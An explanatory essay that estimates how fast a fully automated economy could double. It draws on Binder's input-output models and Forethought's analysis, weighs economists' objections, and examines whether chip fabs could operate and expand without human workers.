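Data on today's industries are a better guide to the first few doublings of an industrial system than bacteria and rats are. Steelworks, power stations and machine-tool factories already make most of what is needed to build more of them, and governments publish statistics on how much of each good they use. Researchers have used these statistics to calculate how fast the whole system could expand if robots and AI did all the work.

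Today's economies can't expand that way because they run out of workers. If a country doubles its number of lathes but not its number of machinists, many of the lathes will stand idle. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that growth could be much faster if factories could make substitutes for almost all human workers. Output would then rise in proportion to *capital*, the stock of machines, buildings and other equipment. He thinks such an economy could plausibly double every month or so. But the speed depends on how much a given stock of capital can produce in a year, which can't be worked out from theory alone.

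### Calculating the growth rate

An *input-output table* lists what each industry buys from every other industry. One entry might give the value of the electricity that smelters use to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder reports that Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and that he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

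To get a growth rate from such a table, suppose that nobody consumes anything and that there is no foreign trade. Industry then uses up part of its output as inputs, replaces worn-out capital with another part, and adds the rest to its capital stock. In symbols:

*x* = *Ax* + (*d* + *g*)*Kx*

- *x* is the yearly output of each industry.
- *A* is the amount of each input that industries use up per unit of output.
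- *K* is the amount of capital they need per unit of yearly output.
- *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year.
- *g* is the yearly growth rate.

The *von Neumann growth rate* is the largest *g* for which output can cover all of this. It is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

If an economy has a single industry, in which each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and requires $1.20 of capital, and 7% of that capital wears out every year, then its annual growth rate *g* satisfies 1 = 0.5 + (0.07 + *g*) × 1.2. So *g* = 0.5/1.2 − 0.07, or about 0.35. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by *g*, or two years.

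Small changes to the inputs change the doubling time a lot. If the factories ran for twice as many hours, each dollar of output would need only 60 cents of capital, and the economy would double in 11 months. If people consumed 20 cents of every dollar of output, doubling would take almost four years.

When an economy has several industries, its growth also depends on how it divides its machines among them. For example, an economy that makes only machines and steel might need a stock of 200 machines to build 100 a year, with half building machines and half making the steel. If 10% of the stock wears out each year, 20 of the new machines replace old ones and 80 add to the stock, which grows at 40% a year. An economy with too many steelworks and too few machine factories would grow more slowly until it corrected the imbalance.

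When there are hundreds of industries, a computer finds the mix that can grow fastest. Mathematicians call the growth rate an eigenvalue and the mix its eigenvector. *Even If Workers Could Live On Air* (2014), a blog post on this branch of economics, notes that the theory's zero-wage case can describe an economy in which robots make robots. In that case, the maximum growth rate is also the maximum rate of profit.

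### Binder's calculation for the United States

Binder applies this method to the United States in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which he revised in May 2026. He uses 2017 government tables that divide the economy into 398 sectors, and official figures on each sector's equipment, buildings and depreciation. He also adds the roads, water systems and public power companies that private industry depends on. He assumes that robots and AI replace all the workers but production methods otherwise stay the same.

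The robots and their computers are capital too, so the economy has to make them. Binder assumes that a humanoid costs $30,000 without its computing hardware. If it worked at human speed almost without stopping and did $30 worth of work an hour, it would produce about $260,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of human speed, the payback time would be nearly six months.

For compute, Binder relies on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second could plausibly match a human brain. A server with eight accelerators delivers about 30 times that and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Running continuously, it could replace about 130 people, who each work only about 2,000 hours a year. At $70,000 a year per worker, the server would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks, though Binder says one week.

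The table shows his growth rates. Under the "emergency" schedule, plants run day and night, as in a war, but with realistic stops for maintenance. The last row is for plants that never stop.

| How plants run | Growth rate, free labour | Growth rate, central costs | Growth rate, costs ten times higher | Doubling time, central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
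| Full capacity, existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

Binder's central growth rate is 0.788 a year on the emergency schedule, a doubling time of about ten and a half months. He also ran a simpler version of the model for 18 rich countries. For the United States, it gave a rate 11% lower than the detailed model did, and he thinks a similar correction would put the typical country near 0.6 with free labour and current schedules. Such fast growth therefore doesn't seem to depend on anything peculiar to American industry.

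Binder later wrote that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the table. On the emergency schedule, a tenfold increase would cut the growth rate by over 40% and lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Growth would still be very fast, but a tenfold increase may not be the worst case, since Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much compute as Binder assumes, a server would replace only one or two people and take almost five years to pay for itself.

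In an economy growing at the maximum rate, construction would account for 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery for 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. These figures are averages over broad sectors, so they can't show whether chip supply would slow growth.

### Delays, scarce resources and consumption

An economy loses more output to delays when it grows quickly. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, materials tied up for two years in an unfinished factory could otherwise have multiplied almost fivefold. To account for this, Binder multiplies the capital requirement by *e*^(*gτ*), where *τ* is the average wait in years. In the one-industry example, a one-year wait for all new capital would cut *g* from 0.35 to about 0.25.

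The average wait is shorter than the construction time because builders install materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, the materials in it wait about six months on average. With a six-month wait for structures and about five weeks for equipment, Binder's central rate falls from 0.79 to 0.66. With waits of two years for structures and six months for equipment, it falls to 0.46.

Poorer ores would have much less effect. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, so companies must process about four times as much rock per tonne of metal. Binder estimates that copper mining would need twice as much capital per tonne in an economy five times the size of today's. But since mining is a small part of industry, he expects worsening ores to lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Forethought likewise guesses that resources won't be a bottleneck,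 because shortages have never capped growth. That record is reassuring, but past growth was much slower, so companies had decades to find substitutes.

Oil is a bigger problem. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain, and Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Coal would last, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. He therefore also calculates growth rates for an economy that runs entirely on electricity, at the costs expected in 2030. The rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage wouldn't last through the night, so a reliable solar grid would need more capital, and the economy would grow more slowly still.

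Binder adds up the adjustments as follows. Each row includes the ones above it.

| Adjustment | Growth rate, emergency schedule | Growth rate, every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The third row looks too optimistic. Binder means it to cover both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, but his figures for an electric economy on the emergency schedule are 0.45 to 0.50, not 0.70. If construction delays reduced those rates by the same proportion, they would fall to about 0.4, which gives a doubling time of about 21 months. His more recent article gives a similar doubling time for an economy without fossil fuels, "closer to two years than one".

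Consumption slows growth the most, and how much people consume depends on their preferences rather than on engineering. Binder uses the Ramsey model, a standard model of saving, in which the best growth rate is (*g* − *ρ*)/*η*. Here *g* is the maximum growth rate, *ρ* is how much people discount the future each year, partly because they might not live to enjoy it, and *η* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *g* is 0.59, *ρ* is 0.1 and *η* is 1.5, for example, the best growth rate is about 0.33.

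Binder suspects that competition would push saving above the optimal level in this model. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the other's production after two years.

### Starting from today's economy

Growth would start below these rates even once robots were good enough, because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries. In the machines-and-steel example, suppose that 100 of the 200 machines make furniture. The other 100 can build only 50 machines a year, 20 of which replace worn-out ones. The stock therefore grows by 15% a year instead of 40%, and growth speeds up only as the new machines are used to make machines and steel.

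Binder models this transition in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He starts with a simple version in which investors put a share *s* of GDP into a separate automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. If capital is worth *k* years of output, the economy's total output doubles after *t* years:

*t* = ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)/*g*

With *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 3, investing 13% of GDP, about what Americans now invest in physical capital, would double output in 4.5 years. Investing just 0.1% would do it in 12.5 years. Binder's own results are about five and twelve years. The share invested matters surprisingly little because a small sector that doubles every year or so soon becomes large. But this assumes the sector can buy whatever machinery it needs to start.

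His detailed model follows 71 sectors and keeps people's consumption from falling. He measures the economy's size by its energy production, because everything else needs energy and energy production is slow to expand. On the emergency schedule, energy production doubles in 2.4 years if new capital is ready immediately, or in about four years with realistic construction delays. With a six-month delay and half of GDP going to investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 more. With a one-year delay and 30% of GDP going to investment, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

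These estimates are for an economy in which a planner always makes the best investment for long-run growth. Real investors would make mistakes, compete for the same machine tools and sometimes build factories that nobody needed. Binder also measures time from the point when full automation is already possible and investors are ready to act. On the other hand, companies might have built many of the necessary factories by then, which would shorten the transition.

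Growth might later become faster than Binder's first estimate. Today's production methods suit an economy with expensive workers, but a robot economy wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or cabs for drivers. It could also build cheaper machines that wore out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage when the economy doubles every year. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder suggests that a robot economy might return to old methods. A steel mill in 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel. Assuming free labour, the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since then, because companies have spent decades replacing workers with machines.

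With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This estimate is less reliable than his original calculation because he could compare only 97 of the 398 sectors with older tables, and even those comparisons often use inflation-adjusted prices rather than tonnes.

Energy sets a separate limit, because a power system can't grow faster than it repays the energy used to make it. If solar panels take a year to repay that energy, an economy that runs on them can't grow faster than 100% a year. A reader of Forethought's note argued that physics would allow a payback time of a day or two, since plants such as duckweed can double that quickly. Binder has since sketched a solar grid with thin panels designed to last only a year. He thinks the grid, including the factories that make its parts, could double in ten days to a month.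 The design relies on a type of solar cell that companies haven't yet deployed at scale, and Binder accepts that robots and chips might be harder to speed up than panels.

### Forethought's three stages

Binder's main calculation begins once robots can do all the work. Forethought's note, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, begins earlier, when AI can do mental work but people still do most of the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages:

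1. AI systems direct human workers.
2. Robots replace the workers, and factories become fully autonomous.
3. Microscopic machines build things on a very small scale.

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them work and advise them. The system could also improve factory layouts or coordinate many people on a complicated project. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from making workers more productive, three from running companies better, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs.

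These factors are probably too generous. The best companies are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. According to figures Binder cites, the best tenth of manufacturing plants produce at least 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. That would raise output by about 17%, not 200%. The two estimates may use different measures, because a company can also produce more per worker by giving each worker more machinery. But this does little to support the higher estimate, since ten times the output would need a lot more machinery, which would have to be built first.

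For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first compares what American factories produce in a year with the value of their capital. The note gives the 2022 figures as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but they must be trillions, because Binder's government data show about $27 trillion of private equipment and structures in the whole economy, and manufacturing has far more than 0.02% of it. The ratio is the same either way, and implies that the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect running factories day and night to more than make up for the cost of robot labour. Better management by AI could make production another two to four times faster, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

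Their other method uses the payback time of a humanoid robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the manufacturer already has a factory, and doubling the number of robots every few months would require constantly building new factories. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing the engineers and managers with AI might then halve the cost of making a robot, which would bring the estimate back down to about a year.

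The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting their first method, which is essentially his calculation with a single industry. Their version is cruder than his because it leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on, and power stations need a great deal of capital. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the payback method, and their note suggests a doubling time of about a year in one place and "a few years" in another.

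They also expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. They think the number of robots would double one to five times before each doubling of the growth rate. Suppose it took three doublings, and the first took a year. The first three would take three years, the next three 18 months, the next three nine months, and so on. These times add up to six years, so by then there would be infinitely many robots. That is impossible, so the learning would have to slow down at some point, but the assumption doesn't determine when.

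### Objections to full automation

Economists who expect much slower growth mostly dispute Binder's premise rather than his arithmetic. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives one of the lowest estimates. He expects AI to raise world GDP by no more than 1–2% in total over a decade, according to *Eureka all day long*, a magazine article on AI and growth. He assumes AI will be able to do only about 5% of tasks more cheaply than workers. If it made those tasks 20–40% cheaper, total costs would fall by 1–2%, so his low estimate follows almost directly from the 5% assumption.

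Acemoglu's assumption relies partly on research from 2023, when AI was much less capable. Binder objects that it amounts to freezing AI at its 2023 level for ten years. That is a good reason to think the estimate is too low, but it doesn't show that AI will soon do 100% of tasks. The two calculations are compatible because they describe economies with very different amounts of automation.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, offers a more general reason for expecting slow growth. Production depends on *weak links*, tasks that hold back everything else, like the last five jobs in the gearbox plant. Jones estimates that American companies have historically automated about 2% of their remaining tasks each year, a rough figure he obtained with an AI research tool. At that pace, it would take 34 years to automate half of today's remaining tasks and almost 230 years to automate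 99%. His model predicts explosive growth eventually, but AI makes output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060.

Binder again replies that freed workers could do the last 5% of tasks until production had grown 20-fold. But at one doubling a year, that would take only 4.3 years. If engineers hadn't automated the last tasks by then, growth would slow to the pace at which people could do them.

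A model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, gives Binder some support. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all the relevant work if it has enough compute. The economy eventually automates every task that holds up growth, although people may keep doing some of the others. In the long run, output grows as fast as compute does. But the model can't be used to show that AI can do all the relevant work, because Restrepo assumes it. Jones and Binder disagree mainly about how long the last tasks would take to automate, which a growth model can't determine.

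Companies might also take years to adopt full automation after it became possible, because factories would have to replace equipment and managers would have to trust the robots. Binder accepts that this might cause a delay of a few years, but considers it minor compared with the uncertainty over whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects adoption to be fairly quick, because such a system could take over a job much as a new employee would. This argument is more convincing for office work than for a copper mine, where somebody has to deliver and install the robots. Still, slow companies wouldn't necessarily hold back fast ones. In Binder's simple model, output doubles in about 12 years even if investors put only 0.1% of GDP into automated factories.

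### Objections to fast growth after full automation

Some objections would apply even if robots could do everything, including one about how growth is measured. Economists usually forecast GDP, which weights each good by its price, while Binder forecasts physical output. If machines made most goods extremely cheap, people would spend most of their money on whatever remained scarce, such as live music or care from another person. If machine-made goods accounted for only 5% of spending and their output grew by 70% a year, while the output of everything else stayed the same, GDP would grow by only 3.5%. An economist who forecast 3.5% growth and an engineer who expected steel production to double every year could both be right. Physical output is the better measure for questions about military power or the number of data centres.

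Standard growth theory also holds that rich countries need new ideas to keep growing, and some economists think ideas are getting harder to find. Binder replies that this theory assumes workers cannot be manufactured. An economy that builds its own workers can grow by making more of the same machines, which is how growth occurs in his calculation. This seems correct, at least until the economy runs short of land, energy or some essential material.

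Demand might be a tighter limit, since people need only so many cars and other goods. Binder answers that people are still far from having all they want. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But ten times is only a little over three doublings, so this source of demand might last just a few years once growth was under way. After that, growth at the same pace would need another source of demand, such as an arms race or owners who wanted bigger factories for their own sake. Both are possible, but an input-output table can't show whether either would happen. Vasco Grilo made a similar point when he reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). He thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

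Governments could also forbid it to protect jobs or the climate, or because they feared losing control of the machines. Binder expects regulation to slow the growth but not stop it. If one American state banned automated factories, investors would build them in another. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots, and any country that refused could become far richer within a few years.

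This argument works best for countries that already have a lot of industry. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* names China and the Gulf states as places that combine a strong industrial base with permissive regulation. A small country without an industrial base would have to buy its first robots, chips and machine tools abroad, and the governments of the countries that make them could block the sales. In Binder's simple model, a tiny investment can grow into a whole economy in about 12 years, but only if outside suppliers keep selling the parts that the new economy can't yet make.

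## Could machines make computer chips without people?

Chips are usually the first item on a list of vitamin parts, yet chip factories already make them with very little handling by people. The staff mostly repair equipment and work out why chips fail, and a factory can't run for long without either job being done.

### What people do at each stage

At the start of the chain, machines purify silicon, clean it and slice it into wafers, while people run the furnaces and learn crystal growing as apprentices. TSMC lists five major wafer suppliers, requires each to pass a quality certification and audits them regularly. Even established suppliers still learn part of the trade in person. In 2025 TSMC sent experts to key materials suppliers to train managers and production staff in statistical process control, a way of noticing that a process is drifting before it makes bad products.

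The next stage is making the *masks*, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. Machines draw the pattern with many electron beams at once, and other machines look for defects and repair them. Engineers choose the material of the blank plates and adjust the process for each new generation of chips. The work is ongoing because every new chip design needs its own set of masks, and TSMC made 12,682 different products in 2025.

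A *lithography* machine then projects a reduced image of the pattern onto the wafer. It prints one small area, moves the wafer slightly and prints the next. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, its latest standard model can print 220 wafers an hour. Software measures the results and corrects the settings without an engineer's input.

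Most of the human work in lithography goes into building the machines and keeping them running. ASML has over 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, including the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, which helps develop the optics. Its support engineers still travel to customers' fabs to maintain the machines, though ASML's *Annual Report 2025* says that they now use AI to diagnose faults, which makes preventive maintenance more efficient.

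Before and after lithography, other machines deposit thin films, etch them with reactive gases and sometimes fire charged atoms into the silicon. At TSMC, an automated transport system carries wafers between machines, and AI helps decide which machine should process which wafers next. Engineers set the temperatures, gas flows and timings, and technicians clean and repair the equipment. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States says leading fabs are already fully automated except for maintenance and repair. The engineer wrote the essay with heavy help from an AI model, so its figures may be unreliable, but this claim is about work the engineer sees every day.

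Inspection is also largely automatic. Optical instruments check that each layer lines up with the one below, and ASML's newest electron-beam instrument scans for defects with 25 beams at once. TSMC uses AI to find defects and to spot equipment that is about to fail. Working out what caused a defect is much harder. The Samsung engineer explains that a change at step 50 may ruin something at step 350, and that sometimes no sensor records the cause. Engineers therefore process real wafers, study the failures, adjust the settings and try again. For the most advanced chips, reaching a high enough *yield*, the share of chips that work, has usually taken one to two years.

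Packaging seems less automated than fabrication. TSMC is still extending its manufacturing software from its fabs to its packaging plants, and it had to develop a new carrier before its transport system could handle the various holders that packaging machines use.

### Plans for autonomous fabs

SK hynix, a South Korean maker of the memory that sits beside AI accelerators, has the most explicit plan to go further. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, its head of digital transformation, Doh Seung-yong, said the company would have an autonomous fab by 2030. His reason was that demand for AI chips is growing very fast, but "semiconductor manufacturing cannot expand at the same speed" (The Korea Times, 2026). New fabs take a long time to build and bring up to full production, so SK hynix also wants more output from its existing ones.

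Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026) describes three parts of the plan. The first is AI that learns from engineers' past judgements and helps with decisions. The second is robots and smarter transport for jobs that still depend heavily on people. The third is a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the fab in which the company can test a new layout or train an AI system without stopping production.

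By March 2026, according to Doh, the decision-making AI had cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half. If that is accurate, SK hynix has made progress on the jobs that people still do. A team that works twice as fast can look after twice as many machines, but the machines still stop without the team. Doh spoke of the robots mostly as a plan. He expected them to make logistics safer and more efficient and to reduce the stock of parts by 30%.

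"Autonomous" also doesn't have to mean unstaffed. Doh described AI that helps engineers decide, and TSMC says the main purpose of its digital transformation is to empower employees. It is introducing robots too, but presents them as a way to make staff more productive. It also gives staff wearable devices so that teams in different places can work together, which makes sense only if it expects to need people on the floor.

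### Moving know-how to Arizona

The skill of running a chip factory is harder to move than the equipment. TSMC's plant in Arizona is a useful test of this because the company had to get advanced production working thousands of miles from most of its experienced staff.

TSMC's early results in Arizona are better than many people expected. The Tribune's *TSMC Arizona project yields profit amid water and labour challenges* reports that the first fab began commercial production in the last quarter of 2024, and that TSMC was surprised by how smoothly the trial run went. TrendForce reports that the Arizona operation lost NT$14.3 billion in 2024 and made a profit of NT$16.1 billion, about $514 million, in 2025. TSMC then decided to open its second Arizona fab earlier than planned, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC runs record profit in 2025* (2026). It now plans six fabs there as part of a $165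 billion investment.

Profit is a poor measure of skill, though, and yield would be better evidence. Large American customers had booked all of the Arizona plant's capacity, and a plant with plenty of orders can make money even if it is inefficient. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, more than doubled its losses over the same year, but that alone doesn't show that its workers had become less skilled.

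Arizona's production is also still small. Wccftech's *TSMC’s Arizona Plant Finally Turns a Profit After Four Years of Struggle* reports an output of 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, with higher labour and equipment costs than in Taiwan. TSMC puts the annual capacity of all its fabs at over 17 million wafers, or about 1.4 million a month, so Arizona accounts for roughly 1% to 2%. The plant also depends on suppliers as well as skilled staff, and a shortage of industrial gas briefly disrupted it in 2025.

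Manufacturing Dive reports that the building for TSMC's second fab is complete and that the company will install the equipment later in 2026. Mass production should start in the second half of 2027, well over a year after the building was finished, even though there is a working fab next door.

TSMC's experience in Arizona therefore suggests that a company can move chipmaking know-how within a few years if the people who have it are available to teach. Staff in Arizona could reach TSMC's experts in Taiwan by phone or plane throughout, and the company's manufacturing software covers all its fabs worldwide. What would happen without those experts is much less clear.

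### If every chip worker vanished

In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could quite possibly take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs, because the textbooks don't contain what thousands of specialists in Taiwan know about individual machines.

He offers no calculation, but ASML's experience with its own old equipment gives him some support. Its PAS 5500 lithography machines date from the early 1990s, and nearly all of them are still in use. About ten years ago, ASML started a programme to keep them running until at least 2035. Some of their electronic parts had become obsolete, some suppliers were ending their support, and experienced engineers were retiring and taking their knowledge with them. ASML has had to recover lost documentation and *reverse-engineer*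 components, which means working out from a finished part how to make it. It has had to do this even though it made the machines itself, still has most of its staff and suppliers, and is dealing with a far simpler machine than an EUV system.

Long experiments would also slow a restart. If a wafer spends 12 to 20 weeks in the fab, a team that waits for each result before starting the next run can complete only 26 to 43 full runs in a decade. Real teams would learn faster because they can run experiments in parallel and test a few steps at a time. But a fault that shows up only in finished chips takes a full run to check, however clever the people or machines studying it are.

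The length of the restart also depends on what remains besides the textbooks. TSMC's employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, about 50,000 a year, so a great deal of the useful knowledge that never reaches a textbook is recorded in a database. TSMC says it has also been turning years of manufacturing experience into standard software procedures. With those files and the settings stored in the machines, the newcomers would start far ahead of people who had only the textbooks. They could also begin with older chips, which have fewer layers and coarser patterns. A few years then seems plausible for the simpler production lines, and Lee's estimate of decades may apply only to the most advanced ones.

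Cotra has two replies, both about AI rather than the rest of humanity. Her first is that AI systems would start with more than textbook knowledge. Automating the specialists' work would be profitable, so companies would already have trained the systems on it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and gets a reward for success.

Lee doubts that running a fab without people would be so profitable. A company would save the wages of several thousand workers, but he thinks the gain would be modest unless the fab also ran much faster. Collier, who chairs the debate, answers that demand for chips is likely to grow enormously and that a shortage of trained people keeps hindering plans to build fabs in America. Cotra agrees that the main benefit would come from building more fabs, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply. Lee accepts that more fabs would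 be very profitable, but he is unsure whether the shortage is of workers for physical tasks or of expertise that is hard to write down, because robots would solve only the first.

The Samsung engineer cites forecasts that American chip factories will be unable to fill 39% of technician jobs by 2030. Even with that shortage, it may be cheaper to train more technicians than to buy robots. The engineer points out that people can train for entry-level jobs in eight to ten weeks and qualify fully as technicians in two years. A robot that confused two similar seals and fitted the wrong one could also cause enormous losses, and chipmakers would want to test a robot for months before relying on it. However, SK hynix is already spending on AI for maintenance and defect analysis, so companies evidently see a profit in automating expertise, which Lee considers the harder part.

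The profit motive for automation is weaker further up the supply chain. TSMC has good reason to automate a job that thousands of its employees do. But a small firm among ASML's 5,100 suppliers might have a dozen people making one kind of valve, and training an AI system to do their work would hardly be profitable for anyone. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs, much as language models learned to write essays and code from the same broad training. If she is wrong, a shortage of valves could still stop production at fabs that are almost fully automated.

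Cotra's second reply is that AI systems might become so good at learning that they could do without the specialists' knowledge. They would read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. This may well be possible, since people developed the industry that way. But they had decades to do it, and at every stage they sold working chips to pay for the next. An AI system that thought a hundred times faster than a person would still wait weeks for a wafer. Better simulations could reduce the number of real trials, which is one purpose of SK hynix's digital twin, but the Samsung engineer doubts that any simulation will soon predict how thousands of steps affect one another.

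AI Impacts, a research group, adds that dexterous robots wouldn't be enough. Most people's hands can do everything a fab technician's can, but those people would still have to learn the job. An AI system with excellent robots would have to learn it too, and couldn't be confident that it had until it had made chips. This objection is strongest against an AI system that had to take over suddenly. If companies handed over the work one task at a time, ordinary production would show whether the system had learned each task.

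### Would chips hold back an automated economy?

The growth models in the previous section assume that factories can expand every part of industry together. Readers of Binder's first post on the subject questioned whether chipmaking could keep up. One thought that doubling production of advanced chips would probably be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, and that doubling it every year with current technology would be hard.

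Binder replied that chips make up only a small fraction of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. If fabs take longer to build than other factories, he said, the economy can compensate by starting more of them. The reader still objected that extra money might not be enough to hugely expand such a complicated industry with such long delays, and that the limit might appear after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside one of his broader sectors.

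Because fabs take years to build, a fast-growing economy would need to have many under construction at once. SK hynix plans to break ground on a $25 billion fab in July 2027 and to open its first *cleanroom*, the nearly dust-free area that holds the chipmaking equipment, in June 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Suppose a fab takes about three years in all, including time to install the equipment and reach full production. An economy that doubles every year will need eight times as many fabs three years later, so at any moment it must have seven under construction for every one in operation. If it doubles every two years, it must have just under two.

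This supports Binder as long as fabs are a small part of the economy. If working fabs made up 1% of all capital, the unfinished ones would tie up at most another 7%, which a rich economy could afford. The Samsung engineer lists other delays, such as concrete that takes about a month to reach full strength and equipment that has to run for weeks or months before hidden faults appear. These delay each fab but don't limit how many a country can build at once.

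The difficulty is getting there from today's industry. ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion in unfilled orders and had sales of €32.7 billion that year, so at that pace it would need 14 months to fill them. To fill a sevenfold order for EUV machines, ASML, its suppliers and their suppliers would all have to expand. According to the Samsung engineer, assembling one EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including setup in the fab.

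The engineer also cites an industry forecast that capacity for the most advanced chips will grow by 14% a year, doubling in a little over five years. With AI that could do all office work at ten times human speed, and with capable humanoid robots, the engineer expects growth of 17% to 18% a year over the next two or three years. At that rate, capacity would double in just over four years, far more slowly than in any of Binder's central estimates. The engineer calls this growth estimate a guess. It covers only a short period, and much of the growth would come from fabs planned before the AI arrived, so it is weak evidence of what robots could build in the following decade.

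Slow growth in chip production matters only if the economy needs more chips than it can get. At Binder's rate of 130 workers per server, replacing all of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take 27 million servers, or 215 million accelerators. His servers use an older type of accelerator with one large chip. If a wafer yields 60 of these chips, 3.6 million wafers would be enough, not counting memory. That is about a fifth of TSMC's annual capacity, although only some of its fabs can make such chips. After four doublings, the economy would be 16 times as large and would need 58 million wafers, which fits the reader's suggestion that chips might become the limit at about that point.

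The answer depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. If it took 100 times as much as Binder assumes, which is within the range he cites, the first 3.6 million wafers would become 360 million, or 21 years of TSMC's entire output, and chips would limit growth from the start. More efficient AI would reduce the number of wafers needed, and software can improve much faster than anyone can build a fab. Binder and his readers therefore disagree as much about how efficient future AI will be as about factories.

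### Falling back on older chips

An automated economy that couldn't make the most advanced chips might manage with simpler ones. Nvidia released its V100 accelerator in 2017, the year before ASML shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume production. Manufacturers therefore made the V100 without the machine in the supply chain that is hardest to replace. We can use Nvidia's specifications to compare the V100 with the H100, the 2022 accelerator in Binder's servers.

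| | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, 16-bit numbers | 125 trillion | about 990 trillion |
| Power | 300 watts | 700 watts |
| Accelerators to match one H100 | 7.9 | 1 |
| Power to match one H100 | about 2,400 watts | 700 watts |

The same computation would take about eight times as many accelerators and 3.4 times as much electricity (2,400 ÷ 700). The two chips are almost the same size, so it would also take about eight times as much silicon. The hardware would cost eight times as much if both accelerators cost the same to make, or four times as much if the older one cost half as much.

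This comparison slightly understates what older factories could do, because some of the H100's advantage comes from better design. Engineers could include many of those improvements in a new chip made with 2017 equipment. But the comparison also understates the H100's lead over the V100, because the H100 can double its speed by switching to 8-bit numbers, which are precise enough for many AI tasks.

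An eightfold rise in the cost of compute would not stop Binder's industrial explosion, since his model still gives fast growth when robots and compute both cost ten times more. The fallback would be a bigger problem if AI needed far more computing than he assumes, because the eightfold increase would then apply to an already large bill.

Most of the chips in a robot don't have to be advanced. Chips that control motors or read sensors can be fairly simple. ASML says that its old PAS 5500 machines produce around two thirds of the components even in devices such as the latest smartphones. Old equipment is also plentiful, since about 95% of the lithography systems that ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use.

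Making older chips would still require pure silicon, masks, gases and lithography machines, and those machines would need repairs. ASML has spent a decade working to keep even the PAS 5500 in use, though its patterns are easy to print by modern standards. An automated economy that relied on such machines would have to maintain them itself or build new ones.

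## How long would data centres and power supplies run without people?

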